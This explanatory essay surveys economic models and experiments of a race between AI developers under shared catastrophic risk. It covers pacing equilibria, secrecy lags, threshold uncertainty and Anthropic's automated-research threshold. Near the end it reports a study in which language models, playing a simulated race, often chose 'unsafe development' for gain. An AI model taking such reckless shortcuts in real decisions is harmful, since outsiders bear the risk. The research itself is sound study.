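*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why companies might keep building a technology even when it is no longer worth the risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Splitting the same total budget among more firms shifts money from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has become worse, on average, than never reaching it.

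Suppose a working system is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe costs every firm 200. Whoever builds the system has a 60 percent chance of gaining the 100 and a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, for an expected value of 60 − 80 = −20. A firm with no rivals would therefore not build it. But if another firm will build it anyway, a firm that loses the race can expect −80, so winning is better by 60. The cost of a catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same for winners and losers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this as the cancellation effect. As Dziuda put it in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

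The cancellation is the no-difference argument expressed in money, and it has the same weakness. It works only if someone is certain to build the system and if joining the race makes the catastrophe neither more likely nor sooner. In the paper's own model, an extra competitor makes the race more dangerous. The model also shows that a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower leads its rivals to slow down, which can leave every firm better off. That gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, so their public warnings may be sincere even though they keep building.

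The model also gives a reason to be careful with limits on computing power. More resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are few enough firms, more resources can also make its arrival safer, because each firm has more to devote to safety. Cutting every firm's resources could then make AGI's arrival less safe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from competing for the prize and how much from each developer bearing only part of the danger it creates. In the model, three companies each choose what fraction of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.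 Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance of catastrophe.

Removing the contest first would eliminate over 90 percent of that difference in risk. Removing the other cause first would reduce the contest's share, so Gan averages the results of the two orders, as the Shapley value does, and attributes 65 percent to the contest. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share falls to 44 percent.

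Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that the companies in the model would choose to race that fast. The model therefore can't be evidence that real companies race mainly for the prize. The benefit of slowing down also depends on the assumption that a year of safety research removes nearly two thirds of the danger at every later stage. Regardless of these numbers, a company that signed the White House accord still has as much to gain from going faster, because the accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

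### What a single choice leaves out

Real developers take many steps, and the situation changes between them. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the American programme became more secretive and spent far more to speed up its work. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race had become more decisive, but in their model decisiveness stays fixed for the whole race. AI development may also have no finishing line, in which case the companies are competing to stay ahead. People disagree about whether "race" is then the right word.

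A one-shot model also does not let a developer see what a rival does and respond. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach their equilibrium by cutting safety a little at a time in response to one another, but they calculate only where the process ends. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that the question of observing rivals therefore never arises. Even the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which choose in every period, consider only how much each side currently knows, so neither can reward the other for having held back.

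Askell and colleagues think one-shot games are too pessimistic because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against cheating. If AI advanced fast enough, though, companies might have little time to do either. Responding to a rival can also make development less safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices earned more immediately, but each added to the player's own risk. The opponent's actions, early habits and the fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe development, so players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices.

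The danger also builds up gradually, but in the 2013 model disaster can happen only at the finish. In Gan's model, danger accumulates as capability grows, but each company fixes its share of research at the start and can't reduce it when the danger rises. A real developer could race while the risk was low and slow down once it became serious, provided it expected its rivals to do the same.

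## When rival developers can sustain a slower pace

Two rival companies can sometimes sustain a slow pace without a regulator or a treaty if each can see and respond to what the other is doing. One-shot models rule this out, as does Gan's model, where a voluntary pledge to slow down fails because each company would gain by speeding up again once the others had slowed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, and ask when a slow pace could last even if both cared only about their own profits. The answer depends mostly on how dangerous the race is, and a small danger isn't enough to keep both firms slow.

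### Two firms and a rising safety level

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, which means pausing, and 1, which means racing. Its capability grows at that speed, and development costs nothing. Safety is measured on the same scale as capability and represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

The danger depends only on the capability frontier, meaning the leading firm's capability. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the safety level. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If development pauses above the safety level, the existing system stays dangerous until safety catches up.

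A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate:

e^(α*A* − β*B*)

Here α (alpha) measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β (beta) measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Suppose both firms start exactly at the safety level. If they pace, they develop at speed *g* and never run any risk. If they race, they pull away from the safety level at speed 1 − *g* and carry on until disaster strikes. Relative to a firm's profit rate at the start, these two futures are worth:

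pacing forever = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing forever = 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + *h*)

*h* is the effective hazard. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the safety level, *h* equals that hazard. If the hazard grows as the frontier gets further ahead, *h* is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

### Three levels of danger

The main theorem divides the cases by the size of *h*. In an equilibrium here, each firm's plan must be its best response from every position the two firms could reach, including those where one is ahead.

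| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Can permanent pacing from a level start be an equilibrium outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing both firms racing with both pacing. When both race, each develops faster by 1 − *g*, and its profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), after subtracting the harm from its rival's extra progress. If the hazard is smaller than that, each firm does better when both race than when both pace. Racing also guarantees a firm at least this much, because a slower rival would only raise its profits, so no promise or threat can then hold it to a slow pace.

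The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts the firm equally whether or not the firm slows down, so slowing down costs it (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. In return, the firm may avoid some danger, but only while it leads, because a leader at the safety level can drop to speed *g* and stay safe until the rival catches up. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)α, this temporary safety isn't worth the lost profits, so the leader keeps racing. If the hazard is above it, even a brief slowdown is worthwhile, and racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium.

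Between the cutoffs, a firm does best to pace if its rival will respond by pacing and to race if its rival will race regardless. The excuse that rivals would carry on anyway is therefore true if both firms believe it and false if neither does. The range between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it is wider when each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits.

AI executives have described something like this position. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Firms below the lower cutoff that cared only about profits would have no reason to want a permanent slowdown, even if every firm joined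 it.

Both firms can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops. Between the cutoffs, this threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the same threat works for a wider range of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and pacing forever is always worth at least as much as racing forever.

They also describe a more forgiving plan, in which neither firm has to remember who sped up or punish the other for it. If one firm gets ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader slows down or pauses, sometimes after racing a while longer. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety if necessary and then pace together.

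### A worked example

Suppose α is 2, β is 1, *r* is 3, safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), and the hazard is constant above the safety level. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, no matter how high the hazard is, because firms that pace never face it. Racing is worth 1/(2 + *h*).

The table below also gives what each firm would get if both had to choose one speed at the start and keep it forever.

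| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Racing against a rival that paces forever | Pacing against a rival that races forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3125 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.3, each firm gets about 9 percent more if both race than if both pace. An agreement to pace forever would leave both worse off, so there is no dilemma between them. Yet if they race forever, disaster is certain, and it comes after 3.3 units of time on average. The firms accept this because they are impatient, and they get half the value of racing within the first 0.3 units.

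The theorem does not settle whether the firms could sustain a temporary slowdown at this hazard. If they were even more impatient, with *r* at 5 instead of 3, another result in the paper would rule that out too, and endless racing would be the only equilibrium outcome from a level start.

At 0.7, the four payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms would race if each had to make one final choice. When they can respond to each other, a firm that speeds up gets 0.370 instead of 0.455, because its rival immediately speeds up too. That is less than the 0.4 it already had, so it has no reason to speed up.

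But racing is also stable at 0.7. Suppose one firm has a lead of 0.1 and its rival always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then resumes racing, it gets 0.354, compared with 0.370 for racing throughout. It gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. Slowing down would be worthwhile if the rival were going to pace once it caught up.

At 1.2, racing yields less than pacing even against a rival that would never respond (0.370 instead of 0.4), so pacing doesn't depend on the threat of a response. A leader with a 0.1 advantage over a rival that always races now gets 0.322 by pacing until the rival catches up, slightly more than the 0.3125 from racing.

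Even so, a high hazard doesn't make unconditional restraint worthwhile. If a firm and its rival start level, and the firm keeps to the slower pace forever while the rival races, the firm's payoff is only 0.238. It loses the market and still bears the risk, because the rival takes the frontier into danger.

The three zones also appear in another model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* includes calculations for a game in which players who always develop unsafely may lose everything. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, only unsafe play is stable when the chance of losing everything is below about 52 percent. Both are stable between 52 and 92 percent, and only safe play is stable above that.

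### Firms that have already gone too far

The example starts with both firms at the safety level. If they are already above it, slowing to speed *g* would leave them in danger forever. They have to stop and wait for safety to catch up. Until it does, their profits stay flat and a disaster is still possible.

With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.7, firms that are level with each other will wait for safety to catch up only if it takes no more than about 0.07 units of time. Otherwise they prefer to race forever. Racing widens the gap as fast as waiting would close it, so after racing together for about 0.07 units, they would no longer choose to wait. At a hazard of 1.2, they would wait for up to about 0.19 units.

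Even if two companies could sustain a safe pace when AI capabilities start level with safety, this equilibrium doesn't guarantee that they would return to that level once capabilities were well ahead. They might then lose too much by pausing, even though both would have preferred never to get there.

### Models that rivals can't see

So far, each firm has seen its rival's speed immediately. But AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so they have time to get ahead without outsiders noticing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag of length *L* between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability affects profits and risk only when the firm deploys it, which is also when the rival learns of it.

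A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When the rival finds out, it can start racing too, but it can't remove the lead. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, breaking the agreement is worth:

0.4545 − 0.0842 × e^(−2.2*L*)

The value of cheating rises with the lag *L*, from 0.370 with no lag, the value of both firms racing from the start, toward 0.4545, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. It reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.20, so firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than that. In that time, a cheating firm can build a lead big enough to make its profits about a third higher than its rival's.

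The tolerable lag grows quickly with the hazard:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At 1 or above, neither firm would gain by racing, even if its rival never found out. Below 0.5, no amount of openness can sustain the slower pace. Racing can still be an equilibrium at every lag, although Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test here, checking only whether either firm would gain by changing its plan at the start.

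The lag of 0.20 is in the model's own time units, not years. If a firm at full speed could double its profits in a year while its rival stood still, that lag would be about seven months. But the same conversion implies that the firms value a dollar of profit a year from now at only about 35 cents today, which would make them extremely impatient. The example helps explain how secrecy undermines restraint, but a regulator can't use it to determine how many months of secrecy are safe.

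Companies could shorten the lag by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier AI models, could work inside the companies and track their progress. This would make pacing possible at more levels of danger. The evaluator would not need the power to punish companies, because the rival's response would serve as the punishment.

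Gan argues that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger created by its own research. The companies would then slow to the pace that was best for them as a group. Delayed publication or private research would restore part of the incentive to race. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the published findings.

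*Racing to Ruin* is less encouraging about detection. In its model, stopping is permanent, the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If detection is slow enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second, so they may go further than they would if they learned of each other's stopping immediately. Fudenberg and Koh show that the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

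The outcome also depends on how strongly each firm suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium leads to disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race forever, and if it is weak enough, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. When suspicion is moderate, faster detection can make things worse, because a firm loses less by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Still faster detection reverses this, since a firm that stops first can then count on its rival to respond promptly.

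### Faster safety work and more patient firms

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because pacing then gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the lower hazard cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the upper one from 1 to 0.4. Firms facing a hazard of 0.3, which could only race before, can now pace. At a hazard of 0.7, where both racing and pacing were possible, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

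The benefit is smaller if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to how far the frontier is ahead of safety. If firms race only slightly faster than safety advances, the frontier stays close to safety for a long time and the firms face little danger. With the same α, β and *r*, racing remains an equilibrium whenever each unit of distance adds less than about 4 to the hazard, even if safety advances at almost full speed.

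The companies in Gan's model, which can't respond to one another, offset part of any improvement in safety by speeding up. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept the same speed. But they also raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Better safety research still reduces the risk, but it reduces it more if companies can also hold one another to a slower pace.

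Patience makes a slower pace easier to sustain only when the hazard grows as the frontier advances. More patient firms then give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of the race, which raises the effective hazard. If the hazard is constant, patience makes both futures more valuable but does not change the cutoffs.

### Restraint while each step looks harmless

These results suggest, though the model's theorems don't prove, that self-interested companies can't sustain restraint while the hazard is small and each step looks harmless. Companies may therefore race through the early period, when stopping would be easiest, and become willing to cooperate only after they have moved well ahead of safety. By then, waiting for safety to catch up may require a larger sacrifice than they will accept.

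However, the effective hazard covers the whole race, not just the next step. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is zero at the safety level and rises by about 6.4 for each unit the frontier moves ahead, with the same α, β, *g* and *r* as before. Racing is almost harmless at first, but the effective hazard is 0.9. Firms that understand where the race is going can therefore agree to a slower pace from the beginning.

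Shared knowledge of how dangerous continued racing would become could hold both companies back. A company that considers only its next step will miss this, because it may correctly judge that one more training run adds very little danger and conclude that it has no reason to cooperate. The no-difference argument assumes that the race will happen anyway, and companies that act on it can help to cause that race.

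This also makes it valuable to measure danger before it becomes obvious. A credible forecast that the hazard will rise steeply could move companies from the lowest zone into the middle one without any change in the technology. That would make an agreement to slow down worth keeping, but the forecast alone wouldn't be enough to make companies slow down, since racing would remain an equilibrium there.

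### Two firms, a known hazard and no outsiders

The model has only two firms. Gan calculates that a racing company will accept one more month of delay only if it reduces the total accumulated hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points with two companies in the race, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. The threshold rises because a company with more rivals bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more customers to win from others. The companies in this calculation can't react to one another's speed, so the figures don't prove that pacing would fail among five developers that could, but they do suggest it would be harder. However, *Racing to Ruin* includes a limit on how far firms will go when everyone can see immediately who has stopped, and that limit also holds for more than two firms.

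In the model, both firms also know the hazard and agree about it, but real developers don't. If one firm believed the hazard was 0.3 and the other believed it was 0.7, the more optimistic firm would expect to gain from racing no matter what its rival did. The cautious firm's willingness to pace wouldn't be enough to prevent a race, and its threat to race wouldn't deter a firm that preferred a race anyway.

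Nobody in the model chooses how fast safety advances. Firms can't spend more on safety, although they can in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and racing doesn't take researchers or computing power away from safety work. If racing companies do neglect safety work, the model underestimates the damage racing does. It also leaves out the possibility that a company that pauses could put the resources it saves into safety and shorten the wait.

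The most serious omission is harm to everyone else, because the firms count only their own lost future profits in a disaster. At a hazard of 0.3, they prefer racing together to pacing together, but this would reverse if each firm also had to bear a further loss of about 0.38 when disaster struck. That loss is slightly less than the whole value of a firm's business under pacing, and a catastrophe that killed many people would do far more harm than that to the rest of the world. Liability could therefore make firms prefer pacing at lower levels of danger, if courts could enforce it.

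Cooperation between firms also doesn't always mean safety. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms are patient enough and their profits grow fast enough, both can sometimes earn more on average by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. This holds even after allowing for the chance of losing everything. People outside the firms would face that danger too, without a share of the profits.

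## Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger point lies

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know exactly where the danger begins, but real developers don't. This uncertainty changes little for an unselfish developer, since a step that might cross a hidden threshold still carries roughly its share of the expected harm. But it can decide whether developers that count only their own losses cooperate. Economists interested in climate change have tested this in the laboratory on groups of people who lose real money if they fail to prevent a simulated disaster.

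### Half the groups fail

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a six-player game from 2008 by Milinski and colleagues that became the model for later experiments. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, all the players kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the version of the game.

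An equal share of the target was €20, which left each player with €20. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €36 when the risk was 10 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €4 when it was 90 percent. So players had a clear reason to fill the fund only at the highest risk, where €20 was five times what they could expect to keep if nobody paid. Even then, only about half of the groups reached the target.

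Everyone knew the target, but players couldn't announce what they would pay, and each could hope that the others would cover a shortfall. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used almost the same game but let players propose a group total and pledge their own share. Neither was binding, yet nine out of ten groups raised at least the required $120. The comparison isn't perfect, because these players were certain to lose 90 percent of their remaining money if their group missed the target, whereas the earlier players had a 90 percent chance of losing it all. Still, the result suggests that many of the earlier groups failed for lack of coordination, not because their members were too selfish.

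### Why a known threshold enforces itself

Barrett gives the theory behind this in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. When avoiding a known threshold is worth much more than it costs, a treaty can succeed because "nature herself enforces an agreement". A country that does less than its part brings the disaster on itself as well as on everyone else.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) turned the theory into a game for ten players. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought by anyone paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

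Without that loss, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and brings back only 5, although it brings the whole group 50. With the threshold, a player's best choice depends on what the others do. If the other nine players buy fifteen chips each, the tenth player can bring the group to 150 by buying fifteen too. Those chips cost €6, but not buying them would cost the player €15.75. If nobody else buys any, one player can't reach 150 alone and does best to buy none.

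The game therefore has two equilibria, as a stag hunt does. Each player starts with €31 and ends up with €32.50 if they all buy fifteen chips, or €16 if they all buy none. Self-interested players can reach the better result, but only if they expect one another to take part.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran the game with 400 students in Germany, who could make proposals and pledges before they bought anything. The forty groups played four versions:

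| What players knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Players cooperated just as well when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but they stopped cooperating when they didn't know what threshold would trigger it. If AI developers are similar, they could agree to slow down even if they disagreed about how much damage a catastrophe would do, provided they all thought it would be bad enough. Disagreement about what level of capability would cause a catastrophe is a bigger obstacle.

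### What uncertainty does to a selfish player

When the threshold can be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, on top of the usual 5 cents, and the chip is worth €2 to all ten players together. Once the cheap chips are gone, another one costs €1, so buying it makes sense for a player who cares about the whole group but not for a selfish one.

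A hidden threshold therefore solves the no-effect problem but brings back the incentive problem. Every chip in the range has an expected effect, but most of the benefit goes to other people, whereas with a known threshold the buyer's own €15 was at stake.

Knowing where the threshold lies can make a single act either decisive or useless, depending on what the others are expected to do. This explains why Barrett and Dannenberg's game differs from the earlier example, in which everybody knew that the danger lay at step 60. There, knowing the threshold gave each AI developer an excuse, because the others were going to pass it anyway. In the game, players expected the others to stop exactly at the threshold, so each contribution was necessary.

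Uncertainty also made the players' pledges less reliable. With a known threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. The two groups that failed did so because one player in each bought far fewer. With an unknown threshold, players proposed higher targets for the group and pledged slightly more, about 16 chips each, but then bought only about eight. Some said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to motivate others. A company's public support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that it will slow down, at least when it has a reason to want its rivals to go first.

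The theory predicts that selfish players facing an unknown threshold will buy nothing, but most players bought some chips. The most common purchase was ten chips, all of the cheap ones, which wasn't enough to save any group. An AI company might likewise adopt inexpensive precautions, such as publishing test results, but refuse the expensive one of delaying a model.

### How much uncertainty is too much

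Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how wide the range can be before cooperation fails. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *W* chips wide. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*W*. If a disaster costs each player *X*, and a chip costs its buyer *c* but pays back *b*, a selfish player will keep contributing to a group that is heading for the safe end of the range only if:

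*W* ≤ *X* / (*c* − *b*)

In the experiment this is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The 2014 paper compares five versions of the game, with ten groups in each. The second column below shows how much one more €1 chip is worth to its buyer when the others have bought enough for it to count.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
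| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they are probably the same groups and not a replication. The middle rows matter most because cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, where the formula puts the dividing line. The six groups that fell short of full safety in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping, but none of the groups in the third row escaped.

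Suppose that, in the example of the hundred AI steps, a catastrophe would cost a developer as much as it earns from thirty steps. By the formula, the developers could then sustain an agreement to stay out of the danger range if that range were at most thirty steps wide, but not if it were wider. The agreement could survive more uncertainty if the loss were greater, as it would be if executives think a catastrophe would kill them. If they think mainly about the company, the loss is limited to everything the company has. The developers would also have to stop at the beginning of the range, where they would give up the most earnings and the danger would look most doubtful.

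Better tests could narrow the range of possible danger points. Hurlstone and colleagues examined what happens when a warning does this halfway through an experiment. In three of their four versions, the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. If the threshold had been $120, its average value, 30 percent of groups would have succeeded with no warning, 40 percent with the vague warning and 70 percent with the precise one.

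With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 30 and 70 percent could be due to chance, but groups did pay significantly more after the precise warning. Only two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 needed to be completely safe, which required $22 from each player instead of $20.

The groups without a warning were more cooperative than one might infer from the 30 percent. Given how little they knew, their best joint plan was to pay about $107 and accept a 56 percent chance of disaster, and they paid $101 on average. When the range of possible danger points is wide enough, even people who cooperate perfectly may decide that complete safety costs too much. Uncertainty about AI could have the same effect on a well-meaning group of developers, and a treaty between them would not correct it.

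Barrett and Dannenberg recommend relying on a rule with penalties for breaking it, rather than on nature's threshold. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. AI companies could similarly agree on an exact limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run. Everyone would know the limit, but exceeding it might do no harm by itself, so a government or the other companies would have to penalize violations.

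### People in an AI race

Unlike these games, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, lets one player get ahead of another. Two players each represent a company. In every round, both choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them forward one and a half. Safe development earns 1 point against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe development earns 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

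Whoever has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The prize strongly tempts players to be slightly less careful than their rivals. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose safety get 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe development just once, that player wins outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect about 99 points. If both choose unsafe development every time, each can expect about 7 points.

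The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time on average. They chose it 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but participants were not. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble did not predict how they would play.

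The odds of an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high when the opponent had just made one. If companies behave the same way, one careless release could lead to others, though a careful one might also encourage more careful releases.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen safety, each extra step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of an unsafe choice. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when each player's opening move is excluded. Among players whose own last choice was unsafe, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with a lead. The researchers looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that neither result proves causation.

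The danger in this experiment also falls only on the player who wins. A reckless rival can take the prize but can't destroy anyone else's earnings, so the players have no shared catastrophe to prevent. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the temptation to cut corners for a prize, but little about whether fear of a common disaster would curb it.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the race game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time, and Google's three Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time. People chose it 56 percent of the time, which was closest to GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent.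 The rules alone don't determine how carefully players behave, since one model was almost five times as likely as another to choose unsafe development under the same rules.

Two of OpenAI's small models also played in races with three, four and five companies.

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

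Neither model became steadily less careful as the number of rivals grew, contrary to what the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict. But adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the table is poor evidence for or against that prediction.

GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing unsafe development 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead. When Pham and colleagues told it to act like someone who enjoys risk, it chose unsafe development more often in the lead than in last place. They suspect this is because unsafe choices put a player in the lead, so the leaders are mostly players who were already taking risks. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the results about people who fell behind.

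Language models also may not understand the game well. Pham and colleagues tested a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the result of a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. Changing the personality described in a model's instructions from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that let AI agents make such decisions would be choosing their attitude to risk when it wrote their instructions.

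### From players to companies

Laboratory games are good at isolating a cause. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the width of the range in which the danger point could lie, and cooperation collapsed roughly where their formula predicted. That would be very hard to learn from watching companies, because they never face the same decision twice with only one thing changed.

The games can't show which side of the dividing line AI developers are on. That depends on how much they gain from each step and how much they would lose in a catastrophe, and researchers can't reproduce either with €15. The players were anonymous and, in Barrett and Dannenberg's version, made one final purchase. Frontier developers are fewer, know one another and can respond to each other's actions, which should make cooperation easier. But they also answer to investors, and people outside the companies would bear most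 of the harm, whereas in the games the harm fell only on the student players.

The players also knew the exact range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely. AI developers have no such information. They have to decide for themselves what would count as dangerous and then judge whether they have reached it.

### Anthropic's moving threshold

Anthropic has tried to do this for AI that automates AI research, which it fears could quickly bring every other danger closer. Its policy has two tests. The first is whether its models could replace its research staff. The second is whether the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities, where automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If either test is met, the commitments that depend on what competitors do apply.

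Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of its models by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81, not by 18. The company compares the new rate with the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI, which it has to estimate because that didn't happen, and with the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI was helping much.

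Anthropic revised the threshold on 2 April 2026, calling the changes mostly clarifications but admitting that some altered the substance. It revised the threshold again on 8 July to settle whether it would count if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed but AI tools brought it back to normal. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable, but it means that a company could have research tools that double its progress compared with working without them and still be below the threshold.

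Anthropic decides for itself whether it has passed either test, and it can judge the second by the progress it expects, without waiting to observe it. This allows an earlier warning, since a company that waits until it can measure a doubling may already have passed the danger point. But rivals can't easily check another company's expectations, and an early warning helps a group cooperate only if its members believe it.

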